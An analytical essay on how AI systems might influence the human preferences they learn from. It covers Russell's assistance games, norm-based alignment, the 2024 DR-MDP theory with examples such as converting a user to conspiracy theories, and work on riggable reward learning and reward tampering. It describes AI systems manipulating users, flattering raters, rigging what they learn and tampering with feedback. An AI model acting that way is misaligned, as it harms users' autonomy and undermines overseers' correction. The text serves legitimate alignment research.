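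In an October 2026 interview, Russell told The Information that perfectly aligned machines, which know exactly what people want, are an unattainable goal, and that he regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014. InternetUA reports the same reason he had given before, that it is extremely hard to turn what people want into a precise mathematical objective. In the 2023 talk, he had also rejected the idea of aligning a machine once and then letting it go. He argued that machines will always be uncertain about human preferences, partly because people have no experience of many situations and don't know what they would want in them. Preference change would be another reason for lasting uncertainty, but he does not mention it in the transcribed passages.

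A month later he complained to ERR Novaator that the way companies train chatbots makes them tell users what they expect to hear, even when it is false. His complaint was about false beliefs rather than changed preferences. His remedy is still a machine that is never completely certain of its objective and falls back on the interests of all humanity when it lacks knowledge.

### Norms in place of preferences

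Researchers around Russell gave a more radical answer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant, which conflicts with Russell's first principle. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and credit Russell with listing preference change among its difficulties.

Their main argument is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. Harriet may prefer one job to another because she thinks the work is more honest. If she is wrong, a machine that has learned only her preference will keep pushing her towards that job. People also face choices between options they cannot rank, which a reward function cannot represent because it gives every outcome a number. Finally, the standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences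 but not which ones are worth having.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an incentive much like the one in the tea example. Suppose an assistant can earn up to 10 points when a user asks for a summary and up to 4 when he asks it to check a proof. If it adds up its points across all requests, it gains by persuading him to ask for summaries. They suggest letting the system rank outcomes only within the same sequence of requests. It would then not rank a summary worth 10 against a proof check worth 4, so it would have no reason to steer him. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

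The same device might be applied to preferences by making Robbie unable to compare futures in which Harriet ends up wanting different things. He would then gain nothing by making her easier to please, but he would also have no reason to avoid changing her for the worse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider preference change manageable when people change because they have learned something, since a machine can then aim at what they would want if they were better informed. But people also drift, choose new ways of life, or adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression, and their later preferences may not be any better informed than the earlier ones. Serving current preferences risks manipulation. Preventing that would require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change, and they do not think it is obvious how to do so. They also do not favour Russell's time-averaged human,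 because someone would have to choose the weights and because they see a person as more than a sum of moments.

They propose instead that each AI system be aligned with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants, an idea they take from the 2016 game. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets her values develop through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them on her behalf.

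Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this when they pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, since the raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. They still regard preferences as useful evidence about values, and they accept them as a target in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

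This proposal abandons preference satisfaction as the goal, so it no longer needs preferences to stay fixed. It removes the direct reward for making Harriet easy to please. But it permits only "normatively acceptable" ways of changing her, so it depends on a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change that they say is hard to draw. Drift is a particular problem because ten years of slow influence from an assistant could look much the same from outside whether it was legitimate or not.

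Micah Carroll, the second author, comes from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, but Russell is not an author. The paper is evidence of what Carroll thought in 2024, not of a change of mind by Russell or the centre. Carroll had not given up on modelling preferences either, since he led the formal paper that he and Russell co-wrote that year. The shift is clearer for the other two co-authors, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. In 2022 they argued that meta-preferences were the key to distinguishing welcome from unwelcome influence, but by 2024 they were defending standards that a whole society would negotiate.

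### The case for keeping preferences

Russell's definition of a preference is a good answer to much of this. In *If We Succeed* he defines people's objectives as their preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles that give each possible future some probability. As in the book, this lets Harriet object to how a machine changed her as well as to the result. Her values and reasons count too, because she uses them to rank the futures. Many of the criticisms therefore apply to momentary wants, or to the ratings that companies collect, but not to preferences in this sense.

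A defender can also ask who has the authority to overrule Harriet. Her objection to a machine's behaviour always counts if the target is what she prefers, whereas a machine whose target is a norm may go on following it after she objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the standards must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. But they also allow machines to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, so Harriet could end up living under a standard she never accepted.

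The two views differ on what Robbie should do in a case like this. Harriet can't decide between medicine and music, and knows she would be glad of whichever career she chose. After long thought, she asks Robbie to pick one and help her love it. If his goal is to satisfy her considered preferences, he has good reason to agree. A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, would explain the options and leave the choice to her. Anyone who thinks Robbie should do as she asks has a reason to keep preferences as the target.

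The definition still does not specify which Harriet does the ranking. Norms are no more fixed than preferences. People's idea of a good assistant will depend partly on the assistants they have used, and a machine trained on their judgements could gain by changing those judgements. If assistants gradually taught people to expect less, a machine that met the lower standard would count as good.

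## The 2024 theory of rewards that AI can influence

In July 2024, Russell's research centre at Berkeley announced a paper by Carroll, Russell and three colleagues, all of whom it listed as its own researchers. Carroll and colleagues define a decision problem in which a machine's actions can change θ, whereas Russell had defined no such game in *Human Compatible*. They use it to compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count when a person changes, and find a serious flaw in all eight. Some reward a machine for influence that people may not want, and others make the machine so cautious that it often does nothing.

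In the published abstract, Carroll and colleagues warn that assuming preferences are static may undermine the soundness of existing alignment techniques. In an abstract on the conference's website, they go further and call the current paradigm "ill-posed" because it does not settle whether a machine should serve a person's past, present or future self.

### A decision problem in which θ can move

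The model is a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has:

- a set S of world states s, and a set A of actions a for the machine;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, each standing for one state of mind the person could be in;
- a transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next θ together;
- a reward function R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for each θ.

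In the 2016 game, the transition function T returned only a new state s. In the 2024 theory it also returns new preferences θ, so the model can represent an action that turns a coffee drinker into a tea drinker. The person no longer acts, and enters the model only through θ and the ratings that go with it. The machine observes θ and knows how each action will change it, so it has nothing to infer. This removes the uncertainty on which Russell's case for deference depends, but it makes a negative result more informative, because if it is unclear what a machine should do even when it knows everything about a person's preferences, better inference will not be enough.

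The reward function for any θ can be used to score any step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. People do have views about times when their preferences will be different. For example, a sober man can object to what a machine would do for him when he is drunk.

A policy π is optimal for θ if it maximizes the expected value of Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), using the same θ for all H steps. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. The designer then has to make a moral choice about which objective U(ξ) to use, where U(ξ) gives one score to a whole history ξ of states, actions and values of θ.

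Influence needs a baseline, and theirs is the inaction policy π_noop, under which the machine always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that results from inaction. Writing ξ^θ for such a sequence, a policy influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal by it influences the person.

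Under this definition, preventing someone from changing his mind counts as influence, just as changing it does. Accidental influence also counts. If an objective rewards a machine purely for acting at random, and random actions happen to shift what people want, the objective has an influence incentive even though the shift itself doesn't increase the machine's reward. Earlier theories of reward tampering generally excluded such side effects. However, an objective has no influence incentive if at least one optimal policy leaves the person alone, even if other optimal policies manipulate him.

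### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example has one world state and two states of mind for Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
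|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even when he would enjoy it, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even when he would not enjoy it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues call it, scores each step by the preferences of the Bob who lives through it. Doing nothing for H steps scores 10H. Showing conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Inaction scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). Natural Bob would score those ten steps of influence at −1,000.

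Carroll and colleagues object to one possible argument for real-time reward, that Bob really is better off if the numbers are right. They say it treats the two Bobs' ratings as if they were on a common scale, and a good life as a sum of good moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A defender of real-time reward could also say that natural Bob should have given a rating below −100 if so many later steps were at stake, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep adjusting their ratings without end.

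Maximising real-time reward can lead a machine to do what none of a person's different selves wants, even when those selves agree. In another of their examples, a man in his original state rates the machine's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Influence moves him into a state where he rates both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, but influencing him twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A machine that maximises real-time reward therefore influences him, although both selves prefer inaction. Carroll and colleagues consider the possibility that someone who takes the ratings as a measure of happiness might still approve, but they side with the man's autonomy.

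Another example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates nudges at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many readers who wanted to protect Bob will be tempted to nudge Diana, but the two problems are mathematically identical, so any objective based only on the mathematics must treat them alike.

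One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. For instance, Bob may not know what the system is doing to him, while Diana may have hired her trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might separate the cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. Their claim about practice is therefore more secure than their claim about principle. But they chose the numbers in the two cases to match, so it would take empirical evidence to show whether methods for learning rewards would often confuse a Bob with a Diana.

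### The poet who hates writing

An apparent remedy is to score every step by θ₀, the person's initial preference. The machine then seems to have no incentive to change that preference, because later preferences cannot raise its score.

Derek's case refutes this. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he knows it may not make him happy. Left alone, he does not pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he finds he hates it. A life of poetry is still the best outcome by his initial preference, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there. His change of heart is a side effect of getting him what he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it. As a poet, he rates his life −10 at each step, so a hundred steps total −1,000, and the total falls without limit as the horizon gets longer.

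A system that optimizes for people's initial preferences can also trap them in those preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the system will try to convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

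One example is a cooking game in which a robot and a person work together. The person at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing a task makes him like it more, so adding a single onion to a pot would halve how much he likes deliveries. A robot that maximises his initial reward has an incentive to block him from the pot, even when the onion would help the team. A robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until he gives up and learns to like adding onions, since each soup needs three onions and only one plate.

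### Eight objectives

In the formulas below, each R is the reward for one step of the history, and sums run over all H steps unless the table gives a different range. EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when the same θ is used to evaluate every step.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_{θ_t} | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into ones who give higher ratings |
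| Final reward | Σ R_{θ_H} | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | Σ R_{θ_0} | Later preferences cannot raise the score | Can lock people in, or push them away from θ₀ |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · R_θ | People should change as they would have without the machine | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still influence them |
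| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_{θ_t}, using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | This rules out all influence | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t} for the next step alone | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to profit from changed preferences | Weakens the machine, and influence that pays at once survives |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_{θ*} for one chosen θ* | One self is the right judge | Somebody must choose θ*, and the machine may push the person away from it |
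| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient π among those with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ | No self should fare worse than without the machine | Often leaves only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for each of their examples. The next table covers Bob, Derek and a reader whose news feed can show him either news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the reader at first but leaves him disillusioned with the feed. In this example, showing news counts as inaction.

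| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader, over one or two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him, given three steps or more | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him to write until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial reward | Keep him as he started | Push him to write | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Clickbait |
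| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Keep him as he is now | Push him to write | Clickbait until he is disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek | Depends on the chosen reader |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward produces an odd policy for Derek, in which the machine makes him write for as long as it can and then lets him stop. This makes sense if stopping restores his old ambition, because the earlier years are judged by his final preferences, and he will then be proud of having written through them, miserable as he was. With Bob, final reward favours manipulation even over a single step, because Bob rates his conversion at +100 once converted, whereas he would rate inaction at +10 if left alone.

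Real-time reward gives a good result for Derek and a bad one for Bob, and initial reward does the opposite if Bob starts in his natural state. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a plainly bad result in all three columns, and in these cases both do so through inaction. The researchers judged for themselves which results were good or bad, and they invite readers to disagree. The natural shifts objective comes from the 2022 work on recommenders, which tested it in simulation.

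### What current training resembles

Carroll and colleagues also match existing training methods to the eight objectives. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning to collect clicks over time comes close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning a user's preferences first and then training a therapy chatbot on long simulated conversations comes close to optimizing initial reward. The chatbot might then encourage unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed at the start.

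The usual way of training chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This resembles two objectives at once, depending on what counts as a step:

- If each fragment of text is a step, the rater's opinion can shift as she reads, and her verdict comes from the state of mind she is in at the end. RLHF then resembles final reward, and the model can gain by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information.
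- If each complete answer is a step, training usually counts only the rating of the next answer and ignores what happens later in the conversation. RLHF then resembles myopic reward.

The 2024 paper describes the fragment-by-fragment reading as something of a stretch, because it treats the model as able to change the rater's preference with every text fragment it adds. That reading also requires raters to start every answer in the same state of mind. Applying the theory to chatbots further assumes that the model can tell what state of mind a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough kinds of people. When these conditions fail, training mixes ratings from different people and from the same people in different states of mind, and there is little reason to expect it to balance them correctly. The direct incentive in standard RLHF is also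 to influence the raters, who are often not the people who later use the chatbot. Applying the theory to chatbots therefore yields hypotheses that have to be tested on actual models.

### How far ahead the machine looks

Researchers had given conflicting advice about the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps a system takes into account. Some recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others found cases where a longer horizon removed it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects.

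A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people. If a form of influence takes ten steps, a system that trains on five-step episodes cannot discover it. A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to gain more reward than it loses, as it does with Bob from the third step. But it can also reveal losses that a short horizon leaves out.

Clickbait shows the last effect. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait at 3 and news at 2, but clickbait disillusions the reader, who then rates news at 1. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 3 + 1 = 4, and news followed by clickbait earns 2 + 3 = 5, so the system saves clickbait for the last step. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and only ever serves news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but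 a system with a longer horizon might also learn to make viewing addictive.

Theorem 1 covers the second effect in finite, deterministic problems where θ has two possible values and one particular action changes θ permanently. Suppose some policy's long-run average real-time reward per step after the change exceeds, by more than a positive ε, the best average the machine can get without causing the change. Then, for a large enough horizon H, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change.

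The proof compares a lasting gain with a one-off loss. Reaching the influence action takes a limited number of steps and reduces reward by a limited amount, which becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. The advantage after the change grows with H and eventually exceeds εH. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same in his case. The condition also does not distinguish good influence from bad. Both a language course that leaves its students permanently happier and a conspiracy feed would satisfy it.

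Under other conditions, influence can become the best policy as the horizon grows and then stop being the best. In one constructed case, inaction gives a reward of 1 at each step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and one point less at each later step. Over one step, influence changes nothing. Over two to five steps, it is possible but worse than inaction. It is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, and inaction is best again from sixteen onwards. In a more contrived case, influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction for every even one. Neither keeping the horizon short nor making it long is therefore a safe rule in general.

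It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may choose one video at a time, always picking the one that gives the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If its owners keep retraining the predictions on the resulting sessions, they are carrying out policy improvement, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between measuring how well the current policy does and switching to the actions that score best. If the predictions are accurate and the users are stable, the recommender converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

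This partly supports Russell's click-through argument, which looked too strong for systems that do not plan ahead. In the example of the moderate reader and the 20 unpopular articles, a recommender that predicts total clicks over 100 articles could learn to start converting the reader, even though it picks only one article at a time. In practice, users also change for other reasons, and recommenders' owners rearrange the results to add variety. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much this weakens the effect.

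### Philosophers on changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because each judgement comes from a particular moment. In what he called the present-aim theory, a person acts rationally by pursuing her present aims and need not give special weight to her later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to the initial-reward objective, perhaps with a new plan at every step. Under the rival self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run. Carroll and colleagues find this theory harder to match to an objective, because it does not specify which self decides what is best.

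L. A. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choosing an experience that will change who you are. Russell left a similar puzzle open in *Human Compatible*, where Harriet prefers A but could undergo an experience that would make her prefer B. Richard Pettigrew disagrees with Paul and proposes that people choose by a weighted average of what their different selves value, so Harriet would give some weight to both her present preference for A and a future preference for B.

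Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's framework as a significant advance but see two difficulties. A person who picks new weights at every decision can keep abandoning her plans, even if the weights are sensible. The weights may also count the same concern twice, because natural Bob's rating of −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist. If a machine uses a weighted average, the problem in the tea example also arises, because enough weight on the later preference makes advertising worthwhile.

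The same philosophers disagree about nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people towards one option. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would accept a nudge if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Bob passes that test after his conversion, so Pettigrew requires that the person approve both before and after.

### What every self would accept

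Carroll and colleagues generalise Pettigrew's condition from one nudge to a whole policy. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Inaction always meets this requirement, so ParetoUD adds a second one, Pareto efficiency, to avoid choosing inaction needlessly. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy that meets the first requirement would be better for one self without being worse for another.

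ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either choice, but gives no reason to prefer one. Harriet's request for help in choosing between medicine and music is similar, and the good assistant described in Carroll and his co-authors' paper on norms would have left that decision to her.

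More often, at least one of the person's possible selves objects. Bob's natural self rejects every conspiracy theory and Diana's tired self rejects every nudge, so in both cases inaction is the only acceptable option.

The rule can also block help that involves no influence. For example, a guest might want coffee, and receiving the wrong drink might be slightly worse for him than receiving nothing. Because the machine could advertise tea, the tea drinker he might become is a reachable self who would object to coffee. His current self would object to tea. The guest therefore gets nothing, although he wants coffee now and the machine has no need to advertise anything. Pettigrew's condition would let the machine serve coffee, because it depends only on what the person wants before and after the act, and this guest wants coffee both times.

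ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this as the ParetoUD policy and mark it as hard to assess. ParetoUD allows the change even though Charlie's rating of his own day falls from −1 to −5. It ranks both policies using the same θ, so the unhappiness of being anxious counts equally against each and cancels out. The guarantee of "no harm to any 'self'" therefore covers only harm as each fixed self would rate it, and changing from one self to another can still leave a person worse off.

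ParetoUD meets the three conditions for repairing the fixed-preference assumption, but only for a machine that already knows θ, which the machine in an assistance game does not. The machine's actions can change θ, the rule specifies that every θ counts, and the person has a guarantee measured against inaction.

### Could θ simply be part of the state?

The coordinator's version of the 2016 game already has θ in its hidden state, so a designer could let θ change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't make a new model unnecessary, because someone would still have to choose which value of θ to use for scoring.

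The notation shows why. With θ in the state, the reward for one step is R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}), which includes the person's preferences both before and after the action. Evaluating the step by θ_t alone gives real-time reward, which has the results already described for Bob. The mathematics gives no reason to favour θ_t over θ_{t+1}, or over preferences the person doesn't have at that step. The DR-MDP keeps a separate reward function R_θ for each set of preferences θ, so a designer can use natural Bob's preferences to evaluate a step at which Bob is a conspiracy theorist.

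The argument for DR-MDPs is that they represent changing rewards more clearly, since they can't express more problems than an ordinary MDP. The paper's second theorem converts any DR-MDP with a chosen objective U(ξ) into an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. The state records the entire history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U(ξ). For real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

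The critic's version is richer in one respect. Its reward function takes both θ_t and θ_{t+1}, so it could give a low score to the change from coffee drinker to tea drinker itself. Carroll and colleagues' R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) cannot do this directly, because it does not take the next θ as an input. They suggest that meta-preferences might be easy to include if the world state contained enough information to reveal θ, which would move their model closer to the one they argue against.

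### Where an assistance game fits

Carroll and colleagues do not place assistance games among the eight objectives. They cite the 2016 paper only as an example of work that assumes one true reward function, so placing assistance games among the objectives requires inference.

If θ is fixed, its initial, final, current and natural values are all the same, no policy can influence it, and the person's present self is the only one to consult. Seven of the eight objectives therefore pick the same policies. The exception is myopic reward, which ignores the future.

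The differences appear when designers use the game with people whose preferences change. The game's reward depends on the θ drawn before the first move, so initial reward is the closest match. Carroll and colleagues also class inverse reinforcement learning, the method from which assistance games grew, as roughly initial reward, provided that demonstrating a task does not change the person. If the match holds, assistance games have Derek's problem too. A machine that correctly learned his initial ambition would push him into a life he hates, even without aiming to change him.

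The match is imperfect because a machine in an assistance game keeps learning. When Derek the poet complains, the machine has to explain his complaints with a single unchanging θ. It may conclude that he never wanted to be a poet and let him stop. That is kinder than lock-in, but it rests on a false belief about his past. Bob's case is worse. If the system accidentally converts him to conspiracy theories and he then asks for more, it may infer that he always liked them. Its formal objective would still be initial reward, but it would act on the preferences of whichever self had supplied more of the evidence.

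Russell's statements fit several different objectives. He comes close to initial reward when he defines a person's preferences as the choice she would make now between films of whole future lives. He seems to want the person to make that choice again at every step, as whoever she has become, when he says that machines in 2099 should serve the people of 2099. Under this repeated version, the AI would push Derek to write while he is ambitious, stop once he is unhappy, and start again if his ambition returns.

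Carroll and colleagues do not expect designers to avoid these problems by learning a person's one true preference, since they doubt that it exists. Even if it does, they argue, learning it would require either a method that corrects every bias in what people say and do, or people who can give unbiased answers. Neither is available, so designers will face preferences that at least appear to change.

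### Limits and later work

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume the machine knows every θ and how each action changes it. They outline a way to learn both by grouping people who share a state of mind, learning one reward function per group, and estimating from records how people move between groups. This works only if someone can observe each person's state of mind. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the machine has nothing left to learn.

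That holds for the question of which self should count, but it does not show how an uncertain machine would behave if it could ask questions and accept correction, as Russell proposes. When Carroll and colleagues compare their assistant with people who struggle to keep resolutions, they even assume that the person cannot switch it off. The example of Harriet, who got her taste for grand hotels from a film, suggests that an off-switch would not solve the problem, but their model cannot test this because the person in it never acts.

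Another weakness is that the baseline, inaction, can be hard to define. A personal trainer can simply stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a system that showed only news would count as influencing the reader. They advise more caution where inaction is hard to define, which is the case for most recommenders and chatbots in use.

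Carroll and colleagues use toy examples with rewards they chose themselves. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often the failures occur. The paper also leaves out explicit meta-preferences, which matters more for Russell's programme because he suggested them himself in 2019. With them, Diana could rate how a trainer changes her, and Bob could object to covert influence itself. Carroll and colleagues leave that extension to others, and also set aside the selves that people aspire to but could never reach.

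They end with a choice. An AI system could follow only policies that clearly add value, though it might then do nothing, or people could judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people already help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

*Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) takes up DR-MDPs and argues for making those judgements openly. It starts from the view that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that robustness makes alignment trivial unless designers also decide how to evaluate changes in preference. It therefore aims for practical ways to govern influence in systems that will shape their users anyway, rather than a theoretical guarantee of neutrality. This is a reasonable response to a rule that denies a coffee drinker his coffee. But a designer who follows the paper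 must still decide whether Diana's trainer may nudge her, and can no longer justify the decision by saying that all her possible selves agree.

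## How far later assistance-game models let preferences change

An assistance game treats the human's preferences, θ, as fixed, and the machine has to infer them. A DR-MDP lets the machine change θ but leaves it nothing to infer. Fixing θ simplifies the mathematics and removes the machine's reason to tamper with the preferences it is learning. A model that lets θ change therefore needs another way to prevent tampering.

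### Learning that a machine cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse machines that learn their reward function while acting on it. In their running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker scores 10 by the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor scores 1 by the doctor's. A child who simply maximises the final score does better if the answer is "banker", and may be able to get that answer by choosing which parent to ask.

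| What the child believes | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Always banker | Always doctor | Riggable |

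A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given a history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if R depends only on facts about the environment μ, so that the history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the reward function the machine ends up with is, on average, the same whatever the machine does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In the middle row of the table, the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

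A chess example shows why keeping the average fixed is not enough. A coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black, and the machine is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the machine is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

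Bayesian learning about a fixed θ passes the stricter test. If θ counts as one of the facts about the environment, it settles the reward function completely, and Bayes' rule supplies the rest:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t π_H(a_t^H | what the human has seen, θ)

Here π_H is the human's policy. The machine's choices and the transition rule T contribute the same factors for every θ, so they cancel. The machine can affect how much the human's actions reveal, but its expected belief after seeing them always equals its belief before. In the tea example, a machine that starts with a 0.5 probability of tea and asks is equally likely to end at 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5.

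Advertising removes this protection if the guest's later preference supplies the reward function. The advertisement then raises the machine's probability that the guest prefers tea from 0.5 to 1 for every guest. The process is riggable because the machine has produced the preference instead of discovering it. The protection remains if designers score by the preference the guest arrived with, since the advertisement leaves the average belief about that preference at 0.5. But this is the initial-reward objective, which can push Derek into a life of poetry that he hates.

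Armstrong and colleagues show that rigging can make a machine act against every reward function it might learn. Suppose both reward functions deduct a point for asking the mother, and the child knows that she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him gives 1, so the child asks her, even though asking her scores one point lower under either reward function held fixed. The researchers prove that every riggable learning process can lead to this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

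A riggable process can also stop a machine from asking questions. In one of their simulations, a robot can fetch money, fetch a stethoscope or first consult a parent, and each step lowers its score by 0.1. The robot has learned that both parents will say "doctor", but until it asks, its formal objective is half the banker's reward and half the doctor's. It therefore goes straight for the money, which scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by that objective. By the doctor's reward function, the money scores −0.1, and fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Russell expects uncertainty to make machines ask questions, but this robot, though formally uncertain, scores higher by its own objective if it doesn't ask.

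Their remedy is to define the machine's objective by a counterfactual. A machine told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write its own. That incentive disappears if the machine is told to maximise what somebody would have written had it never been switched on, because nothing it writes changes what would have happened without it. Applied to preferences, this remedy resembles the natural-shifts objective in the 2024 theory, and it too would ignore any welcome change that the machine had brought about.

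They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the machine runs. This is awkward for anyone who wants machines to remain open to correction, because the more freely people can redefine the goal later, the more a machine may gain by influencing their choice.

### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward function people intend from the one the machine runs. Feedback tampering means influencing how people train or update the machine's reward function in ways that break the conditions they were relying on. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects the reward. The robot can score more by avoiding the user and stepping on tiles that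 make it receive reward for both rocks and diamonds.

They look for such incentives by drawing causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A machine can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the machine's action to its reward. They class the 2016 game as "direct learning", in which the machine optimises the intended reward function itself and treats human behaviour as data about it. No arrow runs from the machine's actions to the intended reward function, so "by definition" the machine cannot tamper with it.

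This conclusion depends entirely on the definition. An arrow from the machine's action to θ would create a path from action to θ to reward, and the diagram could no longer rule out an incentive. The path would not prove that an incentive exists, because a diagram can only show that one is absent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their whole analysis concerns a fixed, intended task.

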